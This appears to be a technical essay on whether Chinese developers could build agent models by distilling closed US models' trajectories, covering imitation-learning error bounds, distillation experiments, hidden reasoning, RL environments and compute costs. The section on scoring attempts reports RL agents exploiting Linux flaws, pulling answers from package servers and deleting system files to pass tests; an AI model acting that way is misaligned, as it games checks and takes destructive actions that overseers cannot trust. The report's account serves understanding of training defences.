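An agent has to continue after its own mistakes, and the teacher's records rarely show how, because the teacher made different mistakes or none. A student that edits the wrong file, for example, becomes more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the records.

Researchers worked out how bad this can get long before language models became agents. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Take a task of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and a student that departs from the teacher with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the teacher's records contain. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

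$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the student can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and the other because that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and a student that never finds its way back loses the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is therefore

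$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

At an error rate of 0.1% per step, this comes to about 5 lost steps in a 100-step task and 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. At 1%, the student loses 114 of 200 steps on average. Its chance of completing all 200 without a mistake is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, so it succeeds about 13% of the time if it can't repair any error. Raising that to 82% would require an error rate of 0.1%.

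The loss grows much more slowly if the student learns to recover. Ross and colleagues show that

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the student itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If undoing a wrong edit takes five steps, an error rate of 1% over 200 steps adds at most $5 \times 200 \times 0.01 = 10$ steps.

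Lowering $\varepsilon$ in those situations requires a different kind of data, which a method called DAgger collects. The student attempts the task, and the expert provides the action it would have taken at each point the student reached. The developer adds those actions to the training data, retrains the student and repeats the process.

Corrections can't help with permanent mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a database. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no method can avoid the quadratic growth in general, even if the student can consult the expert while it works. But in programming, an agent can usually restore a file and run the tests again, so coding may be one of the easier long tasks to learn by imitation.

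### Experiments in which imitation worked

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had early success using a closed American model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the teacher. In *SWE-smith*, they built a tool that plants bugs in real Python projects and keeps the ones that make the projects' tests fail. Claude tried to fix thousands of these bugs, and the team trained a 32-billion-parameter (32B) Alibaba model on 5,016 of its successful trajectories. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, rose from about 7% to 40%. The training data excluded those 12 projects, so the student hadn't just memorised their code from the trajectories.

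In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used far more data. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 make five attempts at each of 25,000 bug-fixing tasks and kept the 71,498 trajectories that passed every test. Training on these trajectories raised a 30B Qwen3 model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22% to 64%. Alibaba's own coding model of the same size scored 51.6%.

Zhao and colleagues' trajectories contained about 3.5 billion tokens, or an average of 49,000 each, close to the 50,000 assumed earlier for the Claude traffic. On that assumption, Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 164,000 trajectories, more than twice as many as Zhao and colleagues used. If much of the two companies' traffic was agent work, they had enough data to repeat this experiment.

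Other papers have tried different tasks and amounts of data. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) taught very small models to search Wikipedia and run Python code in tasks of at most five steps. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied training for tasks in a command shell. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to teach models to fix bugs and operate everyday apps. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used only 78 trajectories, which four PhD students produced by working alongside GPT-5.

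| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Trajectories | Test | Before | After | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32B | 5,016 | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8% | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3, 30B | 71,498 | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3, 32B | 2,970 | SWE-bench Verified | 5.8% | 35.2% | 88.2% |
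| Kopiczko and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3, 32B | 270 | AppWorld (everyday apps) | 11.5% | 59.1% | 89.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, command shell | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3, 32B | about 15,300 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4% | 24.3% | 39.3% |
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 32B | Qwen 2.5, 3B | up to 3,000 | Average of eight short tests | 21.2% | 33.6% | 46.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | GPT-5 | GLM-4.5, 355B | 78 | AgencyBench | 45.1% | 73.5% | – |

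No student in the table matched its teacher, but in five of the six cases with a teacher's score, the student closed at least half the gap.

Part of each gain probably comes from learning to use a particular harness. Before any training, Qwen3-32B solved 5.8% of SWE-bench Verified in Kopiczko and colleagues' harness, but about 23% in the harness used by the developers of DeepSWE, another coding agent. Kang and colleagues report that most of their untrained student models often wrote code that the harness couldn't read. Fixing that makes an agent much more useful, but it is very different from learning how to find a difficult bug.

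*LIMI* is the closest of these experiments to what US officials describe, because it trained a large Chinese agent model on a closed American model's work. After training on 78 examples, GLM-4.5 gained 28 points on AgencyBench, which has ten staged tasks such as building a chat program and then adding search. Its average on seven other tests rose only from 42.1% to 45.6% with the same command-line tools, and by about one point without them. GLM-4.5 was already a capable agent, so the examples probably showed it how to apply existing skills to tasks like those in AgencyBench. A large gain after distillation can therefore come mostly from the developer's own earlier work on the student model.

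### Cases where the teacher's data made the student worse

Researchers have doubted since the early days of ChatGPT that imitation produces capable models. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) describes open models of up to 13B parameters trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that ChatGPT's answers didn't cover well. The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. The results in the table can't come from style alone, because an agent that only sounds right fails when its work is tested.

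Training on an agent's recorded work can also make a model worse. Xiao and colleagues trained GLM-4.5 on three existing sets of agent trajectories. Its AgencyBench score rose from 45.1% to 47.8% with one set, but fell to 36.7% with a set of 7,610 web trajectories and to 29.2% with a third set of 260 trajectories. The SWE-smith team found that too many trajectories from the same easy tasks made its student model worse, so it kept at most three per task. Interconnects reports that researchers have seen many cases of a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly harming a student.

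Claude was a surprisingly poor teacher model in command-shell experiments by Yang, Tao and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Nanyang Technological University. They trained the same student models on each of four models' trajectories, using 8,100 tasks that all four had solved.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per task | 32B student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 15.5% |
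| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 20.6% |

The researchers think the difference comes from how often each teacher looks before it acts. DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to read a file before editing it and check the result, while Claude often went straight to the fix. Claude may not need to look, but a weaker student that copies the shortcut will often guess wrong. When the researchers left DeepSeek's inspection steps in the student's context but stopped training it to produce them, its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%.

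This doesn't protect Claude from copying for long, because a customer can ask it to work differently. When the researchers told Claude to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before changing anything, the student trained on its new trajectories scored 19.5%. Claude had also written the tasks, including the instructions, starting files and tests, and these could still have been very useful to a company that gained little from its demonstrations.

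There is less agreement about whether students need to see mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that keeping only clean successes can remove examples of an agent noticing and repairing an error. But when Yang, Tao and colleagues compared training on DeepSeek's longest and shortest successful attempts at the same tasks, the longer attempts, which contained more errors, produced a slightly weaker student. Perhaps DeepSeek's errors didn't help because a student needs practice recovering from its own.

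### Whether copied skills survive a change of rules

A student that has learned a skill should cope when the details of the task change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with an 11B model that reads text and images. In one task, the model was trained to follow directions through a city using compass commands such as "north", then tested with relative commands such as "left". Further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered its share of correct steps on the test from 80.8% to 1.3%, while switching to reinforcement learning (RL) instead raised it to 91.8%. In a card game where the value of the picture cards changed, SFT lowered the success rate from 11.5% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%.

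For a copied agent, the equivalent would be a move to a harness with different tools. A student trained only on Claude Code sessions might keep writing commands that exist only in Claude Code. That would be fairly easy to fix with trajectories from several harnesses. The problem would be more serious if the student had also memorised when to search, test or give up, without learning what those decisions depend on.

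Later work suggests that the title of Chu and colleagues' paper is too sweeping. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the difference partly to data and proposes filtering the examples to bring SFT closer to RL. It also notes that SFT on a stronger model's outputs can beat RL in fairly small models. Kang and colleagues trained their student models on one set of factual questions and one set of math problems, then also tested them on six other sets. The 3B student improved on all six, and its score on arithmetic with large numbers rose from 25.8% to 64.2%.

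The SWE-smith result also carried over to new projects. But the harness and the general form of the task stayed the same in both experiments, so they were easier tests than the one Chu and colleagues set. They do show that a student can learn more than a list of fixes from trajectories.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports one of the most direct comparisons, between two models built from the same 32B Qwen base. One went through more than 10,000 steps of RL, and the other trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1.

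| Test | RL alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation beat RL on every test and needed much less computing. If a good teacher model exists, running RL from scratch on a medium-sized model looks like a poor use of chips. But these tests don't involve tools or long tasks, and DeepSeek could train on R1's full reasoning, while customers of a closed API don't get to see all of the model's reasoning. R1's own reasoning ability came from RL on a much larger model. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing models would still require stronger base models and more RL.

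Coding agents offer a rougher comparison on long tasks. In 2025, the DeepSWE team trained Qwen3-32B with RL alone, using about 4,500 tasks and 64 Nvidia H100 chips for six days. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 23% to 42.2%. Zhao and colleagues list another agent, SWE-Lego, whose developers trained the same Qwen model with SFT and reached 52.6%. The ten-point gap suggests that good demonstrations can beat a small RL run, although the harnesses, tasks and amounts of computing also differed. A leading developer's RL run is far larger than DeepSWE's, and nobody has published a fair comparison at that scale.

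RL on agent tasks is also slow. DeepSeek says it did little large-scale RL on software engineering for R1 because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and that R1 therefore improved little over DeepSeek-V3 on such tasks. When *DeepSeek-R1* came out, copied trajectories would have been most valuable in software engineering, where a developer's own RL was weakest.

Demonstrations can also hold a model back at first. During R1's development, a version that started from a small set of examples scored 59.0% on AIME, against 77.9% for the version trained by RL alone. After its own round of RL it reached 74.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek suggests that demonstrations may discourage a model from finding better ways to reason, especially if they leave out the checking and second thoughts. (It was writing about human demonstrations, but trajectories with the reasoning removed have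 a similar problem.)

In practice a developer doesn't have to choose. Chu and colleagues found that some SFT was necessary before RL, because it made the model's output consistent enough to score. Copying can also make RL more productive by leaving fewer tasks on which every attempt fails. Take the scores of 3.4% and 24.3% that Qwen3-32B got on Terminal-Bench before and after imitation, and suppose for simplicity that all tasks are equally hard. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is then

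$$1-(1-0.034)^8 \approx 0.24 \quad\text{before, and}\quad 1-(1-0.243)^8 \approx 0.89 \quad\text{after.}$$

Before imitation, about three quarters of the computing used for attempts would be wasted. Avoiding that waste would greatly help a company with few chips, even if most of the finished agent's skill later came from RL.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation, which Moonshot used as the last step in training K3, combines imitation with RL by having a teacher score each token of the student's own attempts. With $p$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, training reduces

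$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\sum_j \left[\log p(y_j \mid s, y_{<j}) - \log q(y_j \mid s, y_{<j})\right]$$

where $s$ is the prompt and $y$ is text that the student generated. Suppose the student gives a 60% probability to listing the folder in the README task, and the teacher gives it 25%. The penalty for that action is $\log(0.60/0.25) \approx 0.9$. If the student instead deletes the README, an action to which it gave 10% and the teacher 0.01%, the penalty is $\log(0.10/0.0001) \approx 6.9$. The student learns which of its own actions was the bad one, in a situation it actually reached.

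This directly remedies compounding error, but a closed API doesn't supply $q$ for text the student wrote. A developer that wants Claude or GPT to correct its student therefore needs a substitute for $q$.

DAgger needs only the teacher's actions, so it works through an ordinary API. The developer sends the teacher the student's history up to some point, asks what to do next and trains the student on the reply. Doing this at every step of a 200-step attempt, with an average history of 25,000 tokens, would take 5 million input tokens, or \$25 at the \$5 per million that Anthropic charged for Opus in February. Correcting 10,000 attempts would cost about \$250,000 and take 2 million exchanges, less than a tenth of the number Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July. Xiaomi may have done something like this when it replayed customers' coding sessions through Claude, if its own model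 had produced those sessions.

Kopiczko and colleagues describe another substitute, from Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in which a model acts as its own teacher. One copy, the teacher, gets extra information that the student won't have later, which could include a closed model's successful actions on the same task. This information makes the teacher much better at predicting the right next step. The other copy, the student, attempts the task without it, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The developer owns both copies, so it has all the probabilities it needs.

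A developer could also train its own large model on closed-model trajectories, then use that model to score a smaller student token by token. With both workarounds, the student learns from the judgement of a model that has learned from Claude, and that judgement isn't as good as Claude's own. Both also require the developer to run RL or something close to it, so they don't replace much research.

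### What hidden reasoning costs the student

Penaloza and colleagues concluded that hiding a teacher's reasoning breaks standard distillation. Kopiczko and colleagues found a fairly simple way around this problem for students that can already reason. They trained the student on the teacher's actions with the space for reasoning left empty, and mixed in some of the student's own earlier writing on other subjects to preserve its existing abilities. When tested, the student filled the space with its own reasoning and still acted much more like the teacher.

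The experiment measured how much the missing reasoning lowers the students' performance by using an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, whose reasoning was readable. The table gives the share of tasks each student completed.

| Student and test | Untrained | Actions only | Actions and full reasoning | Actions and short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AppWorld | 7.3% | 17.9% | 29.2% | 34.5% |
| 32B, AppWorld | 11.5% | 25.4% | 27.8% | 29.8% |
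| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 2.7% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| 32B, SWE-bench Verified | 5.8% | 14.3% | 21.1% | 21.7% |

Training the student without any of the reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in one case and 7 in another, but made little difference in the other two. Using summaries of about 20 to 26 tokens per step avoided that loss and worked slightly better than using the full reasoning, although only one of the four differences was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that small models learn poorly from a strong model's reasoning.

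The method also worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose full reasoning the researchers never saw. The 32B student scored 44.4% on AppWorld when trained on Luna's actions alone and 59.1% when trained on its actions and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's API returns, so the summaries help a copier considerably. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that students still gained some mathematical ability from commercial models' reasoning summaries.

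Withholding the summaries wouldn't remove all of that advantage. Kopiczko and colleagues gave a model the task, the latest result and the action taken, but not the teacher's reasoning, and had it explain each action afterwards. Training on these invented explanations gave the 4B student about two thirds of the benefit of real summaries. The requests for reconstructed reasoning that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek could have been useful for the same reason.

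But small mistakes in using the data could lower performance sharply. When the researchers kept the comments that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote around its actions, the 4B student trained without summaries scored 5.6%, worse than with no training. Removing the comments raised its score to 35.1%. Putting the summary inside the reasoning space instead of after it reduced performance by 14 points. *AgentTune* (2026) reports a smaller drop of 4.8 points on a legal test when a 0.5B model was trained to predict the tools' results as well as the teacher's actions. A company that simply bought millions of exchanges and trained on them could easily have gained much less from them than one with a good research team.

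These results probably understate how much hiding a teacher's reasoning hurts the student model on harder problems. The open teacher wrote only about 80 to 120 tokens of reasoning per step, so there was little to hide. A leading model may write thousands of tokens at a difficult step, far more than a one- or two-sentence summary can convey. Only OpenAI has GPT-5.6 Luna's full reasoning, so outsiders can't compare it with the summaries.

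### From small students to leading agents

There is good evidence that training on trajectories teaches models of up to about 32B parameters more than the format of tool calls. Student models fixed bugs in projects they hadn't trained on and operated apps in new tasks. These skills go somewhat beyond the useful first habits that Lambert expects, at least for students that start out as weak agents.

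The tasks were short, however. The four teachers in the command-shell comparison averaged between 3.8 and 7.3 turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 17 in both of its environments. Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 100. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step and can't repair mistakes still finishes a 17-step task 84% of the time, so compounding error has little visible effect. It matters far more when an agent makes hundreds of tool calls, and none of these experiments measured whether a student could sustain a task of that length.

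More data may not be enough to close the remaining gap. Yang, Tao and colleagues list another version of Qwen3-32B that other developers trained on 490,500 trajectories, about 30 times as many as Yang and Tao's team used. It scored 27.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, only three points more than the team's own model, while GPT-5.5 scored 82%. But the teacher for both sets was DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored only 39.3%, and a 32B model may be too small. A larger student with a better teacher might do much better.

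Some evidence suggests that larger students learn more from the same records. *SWE-Dev* (2025) found that additional trajectories helped larger models more. In the command-shell experiments, training on 2,500 failed DeepSeek trajectories raised the 32B student's score to 16.1%, slightly higher than training on 8,100 successful Claude trajectories did. The 8B student reached only 3.5%. The larger model apparently learned good working habits even from failed attempts.

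A leading Chinese developer's student model, by contrast, may have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, and it has often already been through large amounts of RL. Kimi K3 scored within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so on many tasks it has little to gain from imitating the American model. Trajectories would help mainly on tasks that the teacher can solve and the student can't. Those are likely to be the longest tasks, where the reasoning missing from the trajectories matters most.

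*LIMI* is the only one of these experiments with student models larger than 32B parameters, and it trained them on 78 examples. A useful next test would train a large open-weight model on 100,000 trajectories from a closed agent, spend the same amount of money on RL for a second copy of the original model, and compare the two in an unfamiliar harness on tasks of several hundred steps.

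## What Chinese developers still had to build themselves

A Chinese developer with 100,000 good trajectories from Claude would still need a pretrained model to train on them, tasks for that model to practise, machines to run the attempts, a way to score those attempts, and enough chips. Chinese developers describe much of this work in their technical reports but say far less about where their data came from. The reports are therefore better evidence of what a company built than of whether it also used outputs from other companies' models.

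### The pretrained model

Imitation works when the student model has already learned a lot about code, mostly in pretraining. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model from July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek pretrained the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens of text and images.

Buying 45 trillion tokens of text from a US model would be impractical. It would cost \$1.1 billion at the \$25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus in February. By the earlier estimate, Alibaba's traffic contained 76 billion tokens of distinct text, less than 0.2% of that total.

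Some output from US models may still get into the training data. DeepSeek says it filtered out model-written text that adds little information, including the output of "less capable models", so the output of more capable ones may have passed the filter. For this stage, DeepSeek also collected records of agents operating computers, but it doesn't say who or what produced them.

Chinese developers also save work by borrowing from each other. genaiassembling traces several parts of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to DeepSeek's published designs, including the method for compressing the model's memory of earlier text. Moonshot didn't need to invent these parts or get them from a US model's replies.

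### Inventing tools and tasks

Moonshot made much of K2's agent training data from invented situations. It took more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It gave different sets of tools to thousands of agents and wrote tasks for each agent, with a rubric for judging success.

A language model then played the user, while a simulator stood in for the tools and sometimes returned partial failures. A judge model compared each trajectory with the rubric and discarded those that fell short. For programming, Moonshot ran the code in real sandboxes, which are isolated computers where an agent can't damage anything else. The process produced tens of thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

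Moonshot says that its earlier model K1.5 and other in-house models wrote candidate answers for K2's SFT data. It doesn't name the models that played the users or judged the results, which could have been Claude or an open model. DeepLearning.AI's article *Born To Be Agentic* also notes that Moonshot doesn't name the models that played the users and agents.

For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek prepared 85,267 agent tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). About 50,000 involved searching the web and 25,000 fixing code. Another 4,417 were general tasks set in 1,827 invented environments.

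One of the general tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, with spending limits that depend on the price of the second day's hotel. To make such a task, an agent fills a database with travel information and writes tools for searching it. It then writes an easy version of the task, a solution and a program that checks answers, and makes the task harder step by step. The program can check a proposed trip quickly, even though finding a valid one takes a long search.

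DeepSeek kept only those general tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model solves 2% of the time has a good chance of passing this filter:

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

DeepSeek says V3.2 powered the agents that wrote the search questions and set up the coding environments, so by late 2025 the company didn't need Claude for that work.

The other large developers built similar systems. They reported the figures below themselves and counted different things, so the figures are better for judging the scale of the effort than for ranking the developers.

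| Model | Released | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Over 10,000 sandboxes running at once |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 20,000 environments running at once |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 85,267 agent tasks |
| Z.ai's GLM-5 | February 2026 | Over 10,000 software environments |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | Over 200,000 environments |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 51 million sandboxes created in total |
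| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Millions of sandboxes running at once |

Moonshot's agent swarm is harder to explain by distillation. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a main agent that splits a job into parts and assigns them to other agents, which work in parallel. This finished jobs up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Moonshot trained the main agent with RL and kept its helpers fixed, so any improvement in score had to come from better delegation. The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. A teacher's transcripts could show a job divided well, but the best way to divide it depends on how reliable the student's own helpers are.

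### How DeepSeek makes one coding task

For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek started either from a popular public project on GitHub or from a coding session that an employee or outside partner had contributed. It kept sessions with very complex tasks or tasks on which its model had done badly. Several agents then turned each one into an RL environment:

1. An agent checks that the project runs in a container and that a program can test it. It picks a starting point in the project's history or the session and designs several difficult changes. For each, it lists the tests that should go from failing to passing and the tests that should keep passing.
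2. Another agent installs the software the project depends on, writes the tests and instructions, tries everything out, and removes any traces that would give away the solution.
3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector agent reads the environment and the attempts. It looks for broken set-ups, tests that don't match the instructions, and ways to cheat.
5. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes the errors or adjusts the difficulty, and the task goes back for another check.

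DeepSeek keeps auditing a task after this, because each RL run that uses the task produces new attempts to examine. It also trains its model to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness, though it says the model is still "far from perfect" at this.

According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, better data and environments account for "essentially all" of the gains from this later training, which otherwise used ordinary methods. V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks on the coding test DeepSWE v1.1, up from 54.4% for V4-Flash. The pretrained model also changed, so the comparison can't show how much the data and environments contributed.

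If DeepSeek is right about where its gains came from, a US model could help write the most valuable part of its training material. DeepSeek doesn't identify the models behind the agents in this pipeline, or the model used in the sessions it started from. Anthropic says that in July, about two months before V4.1-Flash came out, DeepSeek was relaying customers' coding requests to Claude and keeping copies. DeepSeek says its sessions came from employees and partners, and none of this shows that they included Claude's replies.

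DeepSeek ran RL inside several versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, as well as in other harnesses. This isn't distillation, because DeepSeek's own model did the tasks and Claude Code was only the program around it. codepointer reports that Moonshot's training system for K3 could also reproduce Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. That makes it more plausible that K3 learned to call itself Claude from a harness's instructions.

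### Running and scoring the attempts

Moonshot ran K2's sandboxes on Kubernetes, a standard system for managing containers. DeepSeek wrote its own software to distribute the millions of sandboxes it needed for V4.1-Flash across machines. It also raised the number one machine could hold from about 1,000 to over 2,500, so a million sandboxes need about 400 machines. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system.

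Moonshot had a different problem with K3. A sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's next action, so the company built a system that saves a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and resumes the sandbox in 49. A paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory.

An API customer can't get this kind of software from an agent's trajectories. It could ask Claude to help write it, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude for infrastructure work. The customer could also now use AgentENV, a sandbox system that Moonshot released for free under the permissive MIT licence in July, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

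Scoring the attempts is harder to get right than it sounds. For V3.2, DeepSeek compared each attempt with others at the same task. If attempt $i$ gets score $R_i$, training uses

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$$

and makes the steps in that attempt more likely when $A_i$ is positive. If one of eight attempts passes, it gets $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$ and each failure gets $-0.125$. A false pass therefore gives the model a strong push toward something that doesn't work.

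False passes do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time and the scorer wrongly passes 5% of its failures. The share of rewarded attempts that really solved the task is then

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 29\%$$

With the same scorer, the share would be 95% on a task that the model solves half the time.

Agents also try to pass tests without doing the task. DeepSeek caught its agents exploiting recently disclosed flaws in Linux and getting answers from the servers that supply software packages. Some agents deleted system files. Moonshot gives no reward for a web project that fails to build or fakes the result, and it penalises several tricks for making code look faster than it is. A teacher model could suggest defences in advance, but developers find many of these tricks only by running their own model and reading what it did.

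### A US model as grader or task writer

Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against rubrics, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. Lambert doubted that DeepSeek had done this during live training, because its requests came from so many accounts.

The number of accounts may matter less than he thought. Anthropic also saw identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across the accounts, and concluded that DeepSeek was spreading the load to get faster and more reliable service. Such a system could support a live run. DeepSeek's newer RL software also lets attempts finish at different times, so a slow grade would delay training less.

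The small number of requests is a better reason for doubt. If all 150,000 exchanges were gradings and each RL step used 1,000 attempts, they would cover only 150 steps, while V3.2 went through thousands. DeepSeek more likely used Claude for an experiment, or to collect examples for training its own grader. By July it was sending enough traffic for a serious run, about ten exchanges per second for two weeks, but Anthropic says DeepSeek used those exchanges to extract reasoning.

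Moonshot relied partly on K2 to grade itself. K2 compared pairs of its own answers to open-ended questions, and Moonshot kept correcting its judgement with tasks that a program could check. Moonshot first trained K2 to judge using a mixture of in-house and open-source data. Some public datasets of this kind contain verdicts from GPT models, so those models may have slightly influenced K2's grading.

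Having Claude build the tasks could replace more of a developer's work than having it grade. If Claude did all five steps of DeepSeek's process, using 500 exchanges per task with an average history of 25,000 tokens and 500 tokens of new text each, a task would cost about \$70 at February's Opus prices. A set of 25,000 coding tasks, about as many as V3.2 used, would cost \$1.7 million and take 12.5 million exchanges. Anthropic had attributed slightly more exchanges than that to MiniMax by February, so traffic on the reported scale could produce the full set.

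Unlike demonstrations, tasks can also be useful when the teacher can't solve them. It's often easier to break a program than to repair it, and the original tests can be used to check a student's repair even if the teacher never found one. A student that practises on such tasks could overtake its teacher.

A developer still has to run its own model to find out which tasks are worth training on. The model learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails, and the right difficulty changes as the model improves. DeepSeek looked for sessions in which its model had done badly, and Claude can't identify those sessions unless DeepSeek sends it the results.

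So this route could plausibly replace most of the labour of writing tasks and some of the grading, but not the RL itself. A company such as DeepSeek, which can already build environments with its own model, would get harder tasks with fewer errors. A newcomer that couldn't yet build environments would gain much more.

### Environments for sale

A developer can also buy environments. American start-ups such as Mechanize make them for the leading AI companies, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on environments over the following year.

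At an assumed price of \$500 per task, buying 25,000 coding tasks from a vendor would cost \$12.5 million. That is about seven times the estimate for having Claude make them, but only 9% of what MiniMax spent on R&D computing in the year to September 2025. Buying tasks doesn't break any AI company's terms of use, at least if the vendor didn't use a US model to write them for a competitor. The buyer might not know whether the vendor did.

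Chinese developers say little about what they buy. DeepSeek mentions "external partners" who return data from their own work with its model, and Moonshot built K2's software tasks from public code changes and bug reports on GitHub. Chinese developers may well buy environments too, but if vendors could have supplied everything they needed, they would have had little reason to build such large pipelines.

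### How much computing RL takes

Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how much computing the student's own attempts take, which Interconnects calls the largest part of RL's cost. About 104 billion of K3's parameters are active for each token. Take 20 million attempts, the lower of the figures that Lambert and Brand recalled for one American company's final RL run, and assume 50,000 tokens each, or a trillion tokens in all. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six:

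$$\text{generation: } 2 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{12} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{23}$$

$$\text{training: } 6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{12} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{23}$$

Generation needs fewer operations than training but usually takes longer, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time moving data. If an Nvidia H100 runs at 5% of its top speed while generating and 30% while training, the whole run takes about 72 days on 1,000 chips, and generation takes two thirds of that time. By the earlier estimate, a round of SFT takes twelve hours on the same number of chips.

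This estimate is rough, partly because a trajectory includes tool results that the model reads but doesn't generate. But it comes to about a tenth of the earlier estimate for pretraining K3, and DeepSeek says post-training V3.2 took more than 10% as much computing as pretraining it. These amounts have probably grown quickly. MiniMax reported in June 2025 that RL for its M1 model took 512 H800 chips three weeks, less than a sixth of the K3 estimate.

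Developers also run RL many times for a single model. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3 with RL before combining them, and DeepSeek used more than 40 teacher models for the last stage of V4.1-Flash. Claude and GPT can't have been among those teachers if DeepSeek only had API access to them, because this stage used the teachers' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which their APIs don't provide.

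As Lambert argues, buying a US model's outputs saves some computing, but perhaps not much. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba produced 5,000 tokens of new text, a model of K3's size could have generated all of that text on about 400 H100s in three months. Claude may be larger than K3, which would raise the number of chips needed, but Alibaba runs one of the world's biggest cloud businesses and could surely have found a few hundred. It probably wanted Claude's outputs because they were better than those of its own models.

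The saving could matter more to a smaller company. Genaiassembling reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked computing power. Chips that are serving customers aren't available for RL, and a company can pay for an API one request at a time.

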